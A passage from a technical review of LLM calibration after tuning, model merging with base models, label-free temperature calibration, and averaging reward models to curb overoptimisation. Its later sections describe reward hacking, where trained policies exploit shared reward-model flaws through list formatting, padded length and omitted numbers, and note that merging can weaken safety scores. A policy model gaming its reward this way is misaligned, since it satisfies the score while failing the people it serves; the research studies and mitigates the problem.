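The same thing happens when models write short answers instead of choosing from a list. Huang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *The Alignment Paradox*, asked five pairs of base and tuned models 22,267 factual questions and measured confidence as the geometric mean of the probabilities of the answer's tokens. Llama-3.1-8B's ECE rose from 0.018 in the base model to 0.262 in the tuned one, and the number of wrong answers it gave with at least 0.95 confidence rose from 38 to 596. Tuning also weakened semantic entropy, which measures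 how much the meaning of a model's answer varies across repeated attempts at the same question, as a way to tell right answers from wrong ones. Its AUROC was 0.78 in base models but 0.51 in tuned ones, close to the 0.5 expected from chance.

One possible cause is the training objective. Direct preference optimisation (DPO), a common tuning method, trains on pairs of responses, one preferred and one rejected. Let $\Delta$ be the amount by which training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response relative to the rejected one. The loss for a pair and its slope are

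$$\mathcal{L} = -\log\sigma(\beta\Delta), \qquad \frac{\partial\mathcal{L}}{\partial\Delta} = -\beta\,\sigma(-\beta\Delta)$$

where $\beta$ is a positive constant. The slope is negative for every finite $\Delta$, so a wider gap always lowers the loss, even if the model has no knowledge that would justify preferring one response. When Huang and colleagues extended DPO training of Mistral-7B from one pass over the data to ten, its ECE rose from 0.282 to 0.410 and its accuracy fell from 47.6% to 42.9%. Ten passes is an extreme test, but the starting value was already high.

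Merging can undo only the loss of calibration that comes from the change in weights. Tuned models usually also receive questions in a chat template, a fixed format that marks the user's turn and the model's. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (Sanz-Guerrero, Mager and von der Wense, 2026) measured the two effects separately on multiple-choice questions. Averaged over six models, tuning raised ECE by 0.131 and the template added another 0.027.

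The template mattered more for short written answers. Huang and colleagues counted 63 highly confident errors from the base Mistral-7B, 1,630 from the tuned model with its template and 864 without it. They conclude that the weights account for most of the overconfidence, but removing the template eliminated 49% of the tuned model's extra errors relative to its base for Mistral-7B, 66% for Qwen3-8B and 85% for Llama-3-8B. Without the template, each tuned model still made at least four times as many highly confident errors as its base.

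### Results of the merges

Hu and colleagues merged each tuned model with its base, varying the tuned model's share, $\lambda$, in steps of 0.1. They mainly used SLERP and checked the results with linear interpolation and a combination of DARE and TIES. None of these methods required further training.

They measured accuracy and ECE on MMLU-Pro, GPQA and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH), a collection of 23 difficult reasoning tasks. On these tests the evaluation software compares the probabilities the model assigns to the listed options, so the model answers without writing out its reasoning. They measured only accuracy on IFEval, which checks whether a response obeys explicit instructions, such as a minimum number of words, and on MATH Level 5, which contains hard competition problems. The next table gives the SLERP results for Gemma-3-12B.

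| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH Level 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 42.4% | 0.024 | 19.4% | 16.3% |
| 0.1 | 43.2% | 0.079 | 20.9% | 23.8% |
| 0.3 | 44.1% | 0.173 | 35.5% | 32.4% |
| 0.5 | 44.1% | 0.265 | 47.5% | 43.0% |
| 0.7 | 43.2% | 0.352 | 55.5% | 48.5% |
| 0.9 | 41.4% | 0.430 | 76.2% | 55.1% |
| 1 (tuned) | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% |

The halfway merge has half the tuned model's ECE, but its ECE of 0.265 is still severe and only slightly below the parents' midpoint of 0.279. Its accuracy is more notable. At 44.1%, it is higher than either parent's, and the parents' midpoint is 41.1%. If all three models are overconfident in every bin, the merge's average confidence is 70.6%, a little above the parents' midpoint of 68.9%. In that case, the merge's ECE is below the midpoint because its answers are more accurate, not because it is less confident.

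Hu and colleagues call the merges a "Pareto-superior" frontier, meaning that they combine accuracy and calibration better than a straight line between the parents would. This is true for Gemma-3-12B on MMLU-Pro, but every merge there is less well calibrated than the base, so an engineer still has to give up some calibration to get instruction following.

Other models did better. The next table compares the halfway merge's ECE with the parents' midpoint.

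| Model and test | Accuracy: base, tuned, halfway | ECE: base, tuned | ECE: midpoint | ECE: halfway merge |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-12B, MMLU-Pro | 42.4%, 39.8%, 44.1% | 0.024, 0.533 | 0.279 | 0.265 |
| Gemma-3-27B, MMLU-Pro | 49.4%, 47.8%, 51.9% | 0.037, 0.478 | 0.258 | 0.219 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, MMLU-Pro | 43.6%, 43.1%, 45.5% | 0.063, 0.451 | 0.257 | 0.148 |
| Qwen2.5-7B, BBH | 53.7%, 53.7%, 55.3% | 0.097, 0.384 | 0.241 | 0.231 |
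| Llama-3.1-8B, MMLU-Pro | 32.7%, 37.7%, 36.5% | 0.059, 0.191 | 0.125 | 0.049 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, BBH | 46.5%, 50.7%, 50.1% | 0.025, 0.198 | 0.112 | 0.036 |

Llama's calibration recovered almost completely in a merge very close to the tuned model. At $\lambda = 0.9$, its ECE on BBH was 0.074, compared with 0.198 for the tuned model, and its accuracy was 51.0%, slightly higher than either parent's. On MMLU-Pro, the same merge matched the tuned model's accuracy with a third of its ECE. How much calibration returns therefore depends heavily on the model and, for Qwen2.5-7B, also on the test.

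Hu and colleagues report that merging improved MMLU-Pro accuracy by more than four points over the tuned parent for the two largest Gemma models, but the base was the more accurate parent, and the best merges beat it by 1.9 and 2.5 points. On BBH, no SLERP merge of Gemma-3-12B beat the tuned model. Choosing the best $\lambda$ after seeing the scores also overstates the gain from merging, especially on GPQA, which has fewer than 600 distinct questions. Using the recommended default of 0.5 avoids this. That value was close to the best for the larger Gemma models on MMLU-Pro, though Qwen2.5-7B peaked at 0.7 and Qwen2.5-3B at 0.9.

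Merging also made outputs more varied. On SimBench, which tests how well a model predicts the spread of answers in a group of people, the best merge scored 20.4, compared with 7.7 for the base and 18.2 for the tuned model. To predict this spread, a model must divide its probability among several answers, which a highly overconfident model does badly.

### The cost in instruction following

At $\lambda = 0.9$, Gemma-3-12B's ECE falls by a fifth and its MMLU-Pro score rises by 1.6 points, while its IFEval and MATH scores each drop by less than one point. Llama's calibration also improves, but its IFEval score falls from 73.0% to 39.2% at the same $\lambda$, losing more than half of the gain from tuning. At $\lambda = 0.5$, its IFEval score is 23.7%.

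Some of these losses may not come from the weights. For Qwen2.5-7B at $\lambda = 0.6$, the SLERP merge scored 53.4% on IFEval and the linear merge 32.7%, yet their accuracies on the other four tests differed by less than 0.6 points. The two methods should produce almost the same model here, and the results on those four tests suggest that they did. A difference in prompt format, such as a missing chat template, could explain why only the IFEval scores differed so much. Repeating the test with the prompt format held fixed is worth doing before relying on the IFEval figures.

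### The cost in safety

Tuning also teaches a model to avoid harmful output, and mixing in the base could weaken this effect. Hu and colleagues tested merges of Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-7B on ToxiGen, where a higher score is safer, and on WMDP, a multiple-choice test of hazardous knowledge, where a lower score is safer.

| $\lambda$ | Gemma ToxiGen | Gemma WMDP | Qwen ToxiGen | Qwen WMDP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
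| 0 (base) | 43.2 | 56.2 | 60.3 | 60.8 |
| 0.5 | 43.3 | 58.8 | 58.5 | 62.1 |
| 0.7 | 54.6 | 58.5 | 58.3 | 62.5 |
| 0.9 | 58.2 | 58.3 | 58.1 | 62.1 |
| 1 (tuned) | 86.4 | 56.4 | 82.8 | 58.4 |

Mixing in a tenth of the base model ($\lambda = 0.9$) removed two-thirds of Gemma's ToxiGen gain from tuning and all of Qwen's. This mix is therefore no longer a good trade-off if the ToxiGen score matters. Such a large effect from so little merging is surprising, and testing $\lambda = 0.95$ and 0.99 would show whether the score falls gradually or drops as soon as any of the base model is mixed in.

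What the drop means in practice is also unclear. Hu and colleagues describe ToxiGen as a measure of toxic generation, but its creators built the dataset for detecting hate speech. Gemma's score stays between 43.2 and 43.3 from the base to $\lambda = 0.5$, as one would expect if the model gave the same verdict on nearly every statement. If the test asked models to classify statements, it measured whether they recognise toxicity, not how often they produce it. Neither test measures how often a model refuses a harmful request, which most people would want to know before deploying a merge.

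Hu and colleagues argue that the base model sets a "safety floor" because anyone can already download it, so a merge that is at least as safe adds no new risk. In their results, however, every Qwen merge scored 1.0 to 2.5 points below the base on ToxiGen, and nearly all merges of both models scored higher than the base on WMDP, by up to 2.6 points. These small differences run against the claim that no merge is less safe than the base.

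A more serious weakness in the argument is that risk depends on ability as well as safeguards. Gemma's base model follows instructions on 19.4% of IFEval prompts and solves 16.3% of the hard MATH problems, while the merge at $\lambda = 0.9$ reaches 76.2% and 55.1%. A model that combines the tuned version's competence with weaker safeguards could be more useful to someone with harmful aims than either parent. The base model is also the wrong comparison for a company choosing what to offer its users, since the alternative to the merge is the tuned model. Hu and colleagues themselves say that any merge needs rigorous safety testing before use.

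### Amplifying the tuning

If mixing in the base reduces the effect of tuning, a coefficient above 1, which adds more than the full task vector to the base, should amplify it. Hu and colleagues tried this with Gemma-3-12B. The last column of the next table uses the fact that average confidence can't exceed accuracy plus ECE.

| $\lambda$ | MMLU-Pro accuracy | MMLU-Pro ECE | IFEval | MATH Level 5 | Highest possible average confidence, MMLU-Pro |
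|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 39.8% | 0.533 | 77.1% | 55.8% | 93% |
| 1.2 | 36.7% | 0.565 | 71.4% | 52.8% | 93% |
| 1.5 | 29.5% | 0.608 | 58.8% | 33.9% | 90% |
| 2 | 11.6% | 0.672 | 10.4% | 0.6% | 79% |

Every ability declined, and by $\lambda = 2$ the model was barely better than guessing on MMLU-Pro. Calibration also worsened, because the model lost accuracy. Its average confidence fell too, from near its maximum at $\lambda = 1$ to at most 79% at $\lambda = 2$. Under the linear approximation for small weight changes, logits keep growing as the coefficient rises, but this approximation evidently no longer holds by $\lambda = 2$.

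### Why mixing might work

Hu and colleagues offer a geometric explanation, in which tuning pushes a model into a sharp minimum of the loss. Confidence is high there, and small changes to the weights greatly increase the loss. The base sits in a flatter region. Because error stays low along the straight line between the two models' weights (linear mode connectivity), a merge can move towards the flat region without losing accuracy. They add that merging approximates Bayesian model averaging, which averages predictions over many plausible sets of weights.

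The accuracy results fit the first part of this account, since the merges of Gemma-3-12B are more accurate than the tuned model on MMLU-Pro all along the line. But Hu and colleagues don't measure how sharp either minimum is, and the CLIP soups of Wortsman and colleagues were no better calibrated than their members, even though those members also shared a starting point. The Bayesian comparison is loose as well, because a model and its starting point are a poor sample of plausible weights. Hu and colleagues acknowledge having no formal theory of why merges beat both parents.

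A simpler explanation, which doesn't rely on geometry, is that moving back towards the base reverses part of the increase in confidence that tuning caused. This would happen if logits change roughly linearly with the merge coefficient, as they do for small task vectors. A two-option answer with a confidence of 0.60 in the base and 0.98 in the tuned model would then have a confidence of about 0.90 in the halfway merge.

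Scaling alone would therefore leave confidence closer to the tuned model's than to the base's, whereas Gemma's average was close to the midpoint. The difference could come from questions on which the parents favour different answers, because their logits partly cancel, as they do in an ensemble. This cancellation could also correct errors that only one parent makes, which would explain the gain in accuracy. Averaging the two models' logits at the same $\lambda$ would test this. If that ensemble matched the merge in both accuracy and ECE, there would be little need to invoke flat minima to explain the merge's results.

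### Is temperature scaling a better remedy?

Hu and colleagues argue that merging is preferable to temperature scaling because temperature scaling can't improve accuracy, needs labelled examples for each task, and doesn't improve open-ended writing. They don't measure how well temperature scaling would calibrate the tuned models.

The first reason is correct, but it also describes an advantage. A temperature that adjusts only the reported confidence doesn't change the tuned model's answers, so the model keeps its instruction following and safeguards. The SimBench result gives the third reason some support, but that reason matters only to someone who wants different text from the model and not just a better estimate of whether an answer is right.

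The second reason was already out of date. Luo, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Your Pre-trained LLM is Secretly an Unsupervised Confidence Calibrator*, fit a temperature without labels by using the base model as the reference. Their method, DACA, gives unlabelled questions to both models and chooses the temperature $T$ that brings the tuned model's probabilities closest to the base's:

$$\min_{T>0}\ \sum_{x\,:\,\text{same answer}} \text{KL}\bigl(p_{\text{base}}(x)\ \|\ \text{softmax}(z_{\text{tuned}}(x)/T)\bigr)$$

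The sum covers only questions on which the two models choose the same answer. When they choose differently, the base's confidence is in a different answer, and including those questions makes $T$ too large. Suppose there are two options and the base gives the tuned model's choice a probability of 0.3. No positive temperature can bring the tuned model's probability for that choice below 0.5, so the best fit for this question is an infinite temperature, which gives each option a probability of 0.5.

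For the tuned Gemma-3-12B, DACA lowered the average ECE over the 57 subjects of MMLU, an easier predecessor of MMLU-Pro, from 0.237 to 0.086. A temperature fitted with labels lowered it to 0.098. DACA removed 64% of the calibration error without changing any answers, while the halfway merge removed 50% on MMLU-Pro, though the two results aren't directly comparable because the tests differ. Unlike merging, DACA can use a reference model with a different architecture. Luo and colleagues used the Gemma-3-12B base to reduce GPT-4o's ECE on medical questions from 0.212 to 0.070.

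DACA works most naturally on multiple-choice questions. For written answers, *BaseCal* (Tan, Yang and colleagues, 2026) lets the tuned model answer, then uses the average probability that the base assigns to the answer's tokens as the confidence. On TriviaQA, this cut the ECE of the tuned Llama-3.1-8B from 0.173 to 0.031. On Natural Questions, which uses real search queries, ECE fell only from 0.453 to 0.246, while a temperature fitted with labels reached 0.046. The method requires a second model at run time, but a small trained projection that imitates the base's final layer gave similar results with almost no extra computation.

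For engineers who only want better calibrated probabilities, these methods are therefore a better first choice than merging, since they use the base's calibration without bringing back its other behaviors. Merging makes more sense for improving accuracy or getting more varied output, and engineers can still fit a temperature to the merged model.

### Confidence in words and after long reasoning

Most users see a model's answer, perhaps with a statement such as "I'm 90% sure", but not the probabilities the model assigns to the options. In *When Linguistic and Internal Confidence Diverge in Large Language Models*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) compared stated confidence with internal confidence question by question in 30 models and found an average correlation of only 0.135. A merge that restores the calibration of the probabilities may therefore leave the statements as misleading as before.

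Mixing with the base can restore calibration only if the base is well calibrated, and its stated confidence often isn't. Sanz-Guerrero and colleagues gave models the four options of a question one at a time and asked for the percentage chance that each was correct. In the next table, the tuned models use their chat templates.

| Model | ECE of option probabilities: base → tuned | ECE of stated percentages: base → tuned |
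|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.057 → 0.109 | 0.173 → 0.414 |
| Qwen3 30B | 0.040 → 0.137 | 0.404 → 0.676 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.103 → 0.245 | 0.521 → 0.677 |

Tuning made stated confidence worse calibrated in all three, and Zhang and colleagues found the same on average (0.191 for base models and 0.287 for tuned ones). But if a merge's ECE lies between those of its parents, no merge of Gemma 3 27B would state percentages worth trusting.

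Long reasoning raises a different problem, because a model that has written out a solution tends to be nearly certain of the conclusion. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, in which a model earns a reward whenever its final answer passes an automatic check, can strengthen this tendency. In *Decoupling Reasoning and Confidence* (2026), this training raised the average confidence of Qwen3-8B on competition mathematics from about 0.88 to above 0.98.

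The closest test of merging on written reasoning comes from Yeom, Sok and colleagues (2026), in *EpiCaR*. They tuned models with STaR, a method that samples solutions to mathematics problems, keeps those that reach the right answer and trains on them. After each solution they asked the model whether its answer was correct and took the probability of "yes", relative to "yes" and "no" together, as its confidence. They then merged the tuned models with their bases. In most of the models, STaR had hardly changed calibration, so a merge had little to restore. For Llama-3-8B, the ECE was between 0.492 and 0.496 at every $\lambda$. Qwen-3-4B was the exception:

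| $\lambda$ | Accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (base) | 40.7% | 0.093 | 0.676 |
| 0.2 | 41.8% | 0.102 | 0.697 |
| 0.4 | 41.6% | 0.143 | 0.746 |
| 0.6 | 42.3% | 0.191 | 0.760 |
| 0.8 | 42.6% | 0.240 | 0.784 |
| 1 (tuned) | 43.2% | 0.273 | 0.765 |

Here tuning had made calibration worse but confidence ranking better. Mixing in a fifth of the base improved both. Adding more of the base continued to improve calibration, lowering ECE, but made ranking worse, lowering AUROC. At $\lambda = 0.2$ the model's confidence was much closer to its accuracy than the tuned model's was, but less useful for picking out wrong solutions. Hu and colleagues report ECE but no measure of ranking, so the same trade-off could have occurred in their merges without appearing in their results.

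Yeom and colleagues also developed a method that trains a model to judge its own solutions, both right and wrong. It lowered Llama-3-3B's ECE from 0.376 to 0.108. Mixing that model with its base raised the ECE again, to 0.167 at $\lambda = 0.8$ and 0.353 at $\lambda = 0.2$, because this time the base was worse calibrated.

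## What is gained and lost when reward models are averaged?

Averaging the weights of several reward models gives one model that guides training better than the best of them alone. In the few tests so far, it has also done about as well as an ensemble, and it takes a fraction of the compute to run. But averaging loses the spread of scores across the individual models, which can warn that a high score is spurious. Measurements suggest that this warning was already weak, at least for reward models that started from the same pre-trained weights.

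### How an ensemble scores a response

A reward model reads a prompt $x$ and a response $y$ and returns one number, the score $r(x, y)$. Developers train it on pairs of responses in which a person or another AI model has picked the better one. Under the usual assumption, the Bradley–Terry model, the probability that response $y_1$ beats $y_2$ is

$$P(y_1 \succ y_2) = \sigma\bigl(r(x, y_1) - r(x, y_2)\bigr)$$

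The gap between two scores is therefore a logit, and one can check its calibration in the usual way. During reinforcement learning, the score is the training signal for a language model, called the policy. No reward model is perfect, and a policy that trains against one for long enough tends to find responses that score well without being good, a problem known as reward hacking or overoptimisation.

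Several reward models offer some protection, because a response that exploits a flaw in one may still get a low score from the others. Coste, Anwar and colleagues (2023), in *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization*, compare three ways to combine the scores $r_1, \dots, r_k$ that $k$ models give to the same response:

$$R_{\text{mean}} = \frac{1}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k} r_i \qquad R_{\text{worst}} = \min_i r_i \qquad R_{\text{unc}} = R_{\text{mean}} - \frac{w}{k}\sum_{i=1}^{k}\bigl(r_i - R_{\text{mean}}\bigr)^2$$

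Uncertainty-weighted scoring subtracts from the mean score the variance of the scores multiplied by a weight $w$ that the engineer chooses. Worst-case scoring needs no such setting, and it works as long as at least one member doesn't overrate the response.

Suppose five reward models score two responses to the same prompt. Their scores for response A are close together, but three of the models score response B high and two score it low.

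| | Response A | Response B |
|---|---|---|
| Scores | 2.0, 2.1, 1.9, 2.0, 2.0 | 6, 5, 4, −3, −2 |
| Variance | 0.004 | 14 |
| Mean | 2.0 | 2.0 |
| Uncertainty-weighted, $w = 0.1$ | 2.0 | 0.6 |
| Worst case | 1.9 | −3 |
| Median | 2.0 | 4 |
| One merged model, if scores are linear in the weights | 2.0 | 2.0 |

Worst-case and uncertainty-weighted scoring both prefer A, while mean scoring produces a tie. The median, however, favours B. *Helping or Herding?* (Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues, 2023) tested the median as a robust alternative, but it protects against faulty reward models only when they are a minority. If the members' weights are close together, the earlier Taylor argument applies and the merged model gives both responses about 2.0. A policy trained against the merged model then has no reason to avoid B, even if the two low scores are correct.

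The cautious rules work properly only if the reward models' scores have a similar baseline. The training loss depends only on the gap between two scores, so a reward model can add any constant to all its scores for a prompt without changing the loss. If one member scores every response to a prompt ten points lower than the others, worst-case scoring returns that member's score each time, and the ensemble is no better than one model. Eisenstein and colleagues prevent this with a small training penalty on $(r(x, y_1) + r(x, y_2))^2$, which pulls the sum of each pair's scores towards zero. Mean scoring doesn't need this correction, because the offset shifts the mean score of every response to the prompt equally.

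### Does cautious scoring help?

Merging approximates mean scoring, so what it loses depends partly on how much better the cautious rules are. Coste and colleagues found that these rules had a clear advantage in some settings. They used a 7-billion-parameter reward model, the "gold" model, as a stand-in for human judgement. It labelled the training pairs for ensembles of five much smaller reward models, mostly with 44 million parameters, which differed only in random seed. In some experiments they also swapped 25% of the labels, because human annotators disagree about that often. They then optimised a policy against the small models and tracked how the gold model scored it.

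One way to optimise is best-of-$n$ sampling, which generates $n$ responses and returns the one with the highest score. With $n$ as high as 12,500, the ensembles raised the final gold score by up to about 30% over single reward models when the labels were clean and up to about 75% when they were noisy. With noisy labels, mean scoring still overoptimised, in that the gold score eventually fell as $n$ rose, but this did not happen with either cautious rule.

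The other way was reinforcement learning with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), where the cautious rules reduced overoptimisation but did not prevent it. Adding to these rules a small penalty on the KL divergence between the policy and its starting version prevented it without notably reducing performance. With a single reward model, the penalty had to be 20 times as large, and performance fell.

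Eisenstein and colleagues reached a conclusion less favourable to cautious scoring rules, using real human preferences for two of their three tasks and reward models with 220 million to 3 billion parameters. Differences between the rules were generally small, though the mean was usually the best or close to it and the minimum was worse overall. The cautious rules did slightly better only with the smaller reward models on TL;DR, a collection of Reddit posts with summaries. Both studies fit the interpretation that caution helps when the reward models are small or their labels are noisy, because their scores then vary more between training runs. For larger reward models, replacing an ensemble with something close to its mean may lose little.

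### How WARM merges reward models

Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues (2024), in *WARM*, were the first to average the weights of reward models. WARM stands for weight averaged reward models, and it came from Google DeepMind. The recipe starts with a language model that has already learned from example answers. The engineer adds a final layer that turns the model's features into a score, and trains that layer alone before anything else. Every member then starts with the same final layer. A random one would distort the features early in training and could push the members too far apart to merge. Next, the engineer fine-tunes $M$ copies on the same preference data and averages them:

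$$\phi_{\text{WARM}} = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{i=1}^{M}\phi_i$$

To make the copies differ, Ramé and colleagues vary three things:

- **Data order.** Each run sees the preference pairs in a different sequence.
- **Training settings.** The learning rate is 0.00001, 0.00004 or 0.0001, and the dropout rate, the share of neurons that training switches off at random, is 5% or 10%.
- **Starting point.** The runs start from checkpoints saved after 8,000, 10,000 or 12,000 steps of the earlier fine-tuning on example answers. The paper names this variant Baklava, after the diamond shape that the diverging and converging paths make in a diagram.

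Members of a soup usually need to start from the same weights, but Baklava only requires them to share their pre-training. Averaging checkpoints from one reward model's training run took less compute but worked less well, because early checkpoints were less accurate and late ones were too similar.

The experiments used the TL;DR summarization dataset, and a large language model, PaLM-L, chose the better summary in each pair. To test the reward models on unfamiliar text, the researchers collected 92,000 comparisons between summaries by other language models. On these, merging two reward models was nearly as accurate as averaging their scores, and both methods beat the individual models. Accuracies were all roughly 76% and differed by less than one percentage point.

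For the main experiments, they trained ten reward models, ranked them by accuracy on the 92,000 comparisons, and merged the best two, the best six or all ten. Merging from best to worst gave higher accuracy than merging in a random order. Because they used the same comparisons to choose the models and to test the merged ones, these accuracies are probably slightly too high.

### Why a merge may discard label noise

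Preference data contain many inconsistent labels. For InstructGPT, an early OpenAI model trained on human feedback, the labellers agreed with one another only 72.6% of the time. A reward model can memorise the wrong labels along with the right ones, and the policy may later exploit whatever the reward model memorised.

Ramé and colleagues swapped 25% of the training labels, fine-tuned reward models on the altered data, and compared merging two models with ensembling them. The merge reproduced fewer of the swapped labels than the ensemble. It was slightly less accurate on training pairs with correct labels, about equal or better on new pairs of the same kind, and more accurate on summaries by other language models. Its accuracy relative to the ensemble therefore improved with distance from the training data, as one would expect if it had memorised less.

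Merging reduced memorisation only modestly. For one pair of reward models, the individual models and their combinations reproduced about 45% to 49% of the swapped labels. Their accuracy on new preference pairs was about 77%, so a model that had memorised nothing would have matched only about 23% of the swapped labels. The models exceeded that rate by more than 20 percentage points, and merging two of them removed at most four points of that excess.

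A feature affects the score only if one layer detects it and the next layer uses it. Let $u$ be the strength of the detecting weight and $v$ that of the using weight, so that the feature adds $uv$ to the score. Suppose one reward model has memorised a quirk of a mislabelled example, with $u = v = 1$, and another has not, with $u = v = 0$. If we average their scores, the quirk adds 0.5. If we average their weights, $u = v = 0.5$ and the quirk adds 0.25. A feature that both models have learned, with $u = v = 1$ in each, adds 1 under either method.

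Ramé and colleagues generalise this with a simplified model in which the features are independent directions and each reward model learns a given feature with probability $p$. In an ensemble of very many members, the feature's weight is proportional to $p$. In a merge of very many, it is proportional to $p^2$, or to $p^L$ if the network has $L$ layers. For a finite number of members, the same assumptions give an expected weight in the two-layer merge of

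$$p^2 + \frac{p(1-p)}{M}$$

A quirk that one run in five memorises has an expected weight of 0.2 in an ensemble of any size. In a merge, its expected weight is 0.12 with two members and 0.067 with six, and it approaches 0.04 as more are added. Features that every run learns ($p = 1$) keep their full weight. This would explain why adding members helps, and why a merge can be more robust to bad labels than the ensemble it approximates.

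Merging can have this benefit, discarding what only a few members learned, only where the scores are not linear in the weights. Where they are linear, the merged model gives the ensemble's mean score, including its noise.

Merging can also discard useful features that only a few members learned. Suppose one reward model in five has learned to recognise fabricated quotations and subtracts 10 points for them. Worst-case scoring can subtract all 10 points, while averaging the five scores subtracts 2. In the two-layer example, merging the weights subtracts only 10 × 1/5 × 1/5 = 0.4 points. The better choice between merging and worst-case scoring depends on whether the features that only one model learns are mostly errors, and the label-swapping experiment made many of them errors by design.

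### Results in best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning

Accuracy on fixed pairs of summaries doesn't show how well a reward model performs when a policy is optimised against it and may exploit its flaws. Ramé and colleagues therefore used their reward models to choose and train summarisers. They scored the results with a "control", a larger reward model with separate pre-training that was 80.1% accurate on the 92,000 comparisons. They also had PaLM-L, the source of the training labels, compare summaries directly.

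In best-of-$n$ sampling with up to 1,000 summaries per post, merged reward models chose summaries with higher control scores than either of the two best single reward models or a two-member ensemble did. Merging six models worked better than merging two. With PaLM-L as the judge, the merged models' choices beat randomly chosen summaries in up to 92.5% of comparisons, and no other reward model's choices beat those of the six-member merge more than half the time. The reward models ranked in the same order when 25% of the labels were swapped.

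In reinforcement learning, the control score rose at first and later collapsed for every reward model, which is the usual course of reward hacking. With merged models it rose higher and collapsed later. The policy that trained for 3,500 steps with the six-member merge had the highest win rates:

| Opponent | Win rate of the policy trained with the six-member merge |
|---|---|
| The policy before reinforcement learning | 99.8% |
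| A policy trained for 3,000 steps with the best single reward model | 79.4% |

Merging ten reward models delayed the collapse further but did not raise the peak. Ramé and colleagues suspect this was because the last four were less accurate.

The AI judge behind the 79.4% win rate, PaLM-L, also labelled the reward models' training data, so a high win rate means that the merged reward model captured PaLM-L's preferences well. This is a reasonable test of reward hacking, since PaLM-L's preferences serve as the true objective, but it is only indirect evidence of what people would prefer.

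The comparison with ensembles is narrower than the comparison with single models. The ensemble had only two members, to save computation, and averaged their scores. It is therefore fairest to compare it with the two-member merge, which did better in both best-of-$n$ sampling and reinforcement learning. This result supports merging over averaging scores, but it doesn't show how a merge would compare with five or six separate reward models whose scores are combined by a cautious rule.

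Ramé and colleagues acknowledge that a prediction ensemble, unlike WARM, can build disagreement into the reward, which gives an estimate of uncertainty and helps limit how far the policy drifts. Citing Eisenstein's results, they add that simple averaging often performs about as well as more complex rules. They also note that an ensemble can combine reward models with different architectures or pre-training, and that a merged model will probably rely on summary length if every member does. They report no calibration error for the merged model, so it is unclear whether its preference probabilities match how often its choices are right.

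### Errors that every member shares

Disagreement among reward models can only reveal errors that some of them avoid. To see how often that happens, Eisenstein and colleagues pre-trained T5 five times with different random seeds at each of three sizes. They fine-tuned every version five times, giving 25 reward models per task and size. These had almost the same accuracy on familiar data but diverged on responses that a policy had optimised. Two reward models from different pre-training runs disagreed on the best of 16 responses more than half the time.

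Reward models from the same pre-training run agreed more, including when they were wrong. They gave high scores to one another's top choices, whereas reward models with separate pre-training rated those choices much lower. This affects how useful an ensemble is. In best-of-$n$ sampling on TL;DR with the largest reward models, the chosen summaries beat those of the untuned policy at these rates:

| Reward model | Win rate |
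|---|---|
| Average single model | 85.3% |
| Five models with the same pre-training | 87.3% |
| Five models with separate pre-training | 90.0% |

Reward models can be usefully averaged only if they share pre-training. Merging them loses the disagreement between them, which is a limited signal of uncertainty. Models with different pre-training give a better signal, so an engineer who chooses a merge over an ensemble of those models gives up more.

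Even separate pre-training left some errors that all five members shared. When policies trained for helpfulness against such an ensemble, the share of answers in list format rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of both the preferred and the rejected answers in the preference data had that format. On TL;DR, summaries doubled in length and copied longer passages from the post. On a news task that rewarded factual consistency, summaries became shorter and left out numbers, which makes false statements less likely but the summaries less useful. In each case, the individual members rewarded the same change.

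No rule for combining scores can correct an error that every ensemble member makes. If all five models give a padded summary a score of 5, the mean, median and minimum are all 5, and the variance is zero. Eisenstein and colleagues suggest that ensembles estimate uncertainty well near the boundary between good and bad responses but underestimate it in regions far from the training data, where all members may extrapolate in the same wrong way. Reinforcement learning pushes the policy into those regions. A merged model has the same weakness, so in these cases measuring disagreement gives an ensemble no advantage over it.

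### How well disagreement tracks error

When ensemble members make different errors, they may disagree more where the ensemble is wrong. Gleave and Irving (2022), in *Uncertainty Estimation for Language Reward Models*, tested this with summary reward models that all started from the same pre-trained language model. Each had its own randomly initialized final layer and learned from a random half of the data.

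To measure error against a known correct probability for every comparison, the researchers trained an "oracle" reward model on all the human data and used it to generate the labels for the ensemble. For each pair of summaries, they measured error as the KL divergence between the ensemble's prediction and the oracle's, and disagreement as the variance of the members' probabilities. The rank correlation between error and disagreement was about 0.25 with three members and only 0.36 with 42. At 0.36, disagreement explained about 13% of the variation in error.

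The weak signal also had little practical value. When the researchers used the ensemble to select 4,096 comparisons for labelling, choosing those with the most disagreement produced no better a reward model than choosing at random. The ensemble's combined probabilities were well calibrated, however, so reward models can give good overall probabilities even when their disagreement is a poor guide to where more data would help. Gleave and Irving suspect that the signal is weak because the reward models share a pre-trained model, which agrees with what Eisenstein's team later found by varying the pre-training.

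### Spread that has nothing to do with quality

Some of the spread in scores is unrelated to quality. In *Risk-Aware Alignment Must Incorporate Reward Uncertainty*, Banerjee, Saha and Gopalan (2024) trained ten reward models with identical data and settings. For each pair of responses, they measured how much the better response's score varied across the ten models, and how much the gap between the two responses' scores varied. Scores run from 1 to 20, and the table gives the average variances over each part of the RewardBench test set.

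| Test set | Variance of one score | Variance of the gap |
|---|---|---|
| Chat | 4.22 | 2.37 |
| Difficult chat | 4.95 | 0.80 |
| Safety | 5.56 | 1.56 |
| Reasoning | 4.71 | 0.09 |

If the ten models' errors on the two responses were independent and equally large, the gap would have about twice the variance of one score. Instead it had less in every category, and about one-fiftieth as much on reasoning. Much of the spread in scores must therefore come from offsets that raise or lower both responses together. On reasoning, the raw variance would suggest a lot of doubt about which answer is better, even though the ten models almost entirely agree.

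This could be one reason why subtracting the variance often achieves little. Banerjee and colleagues found another in simulations where they knew the true rewards and variances. Subtraction penalised every uncertain response, including good ones, and uncertain responses were no worse than others on average. With 100 possible responses, the probability that optimisation would leave the policy no better than it was at the start was 19% when they ignored uncertainty, 20% with a variance penalty of $w = 0.1$, and 33% with $w = 1$.

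Their alternative is to divide by the variance. For a response with average score $R$ and variance $\sigma^2$, the training signal is

$$S = \frac{R - c}{\sigma^2}$$

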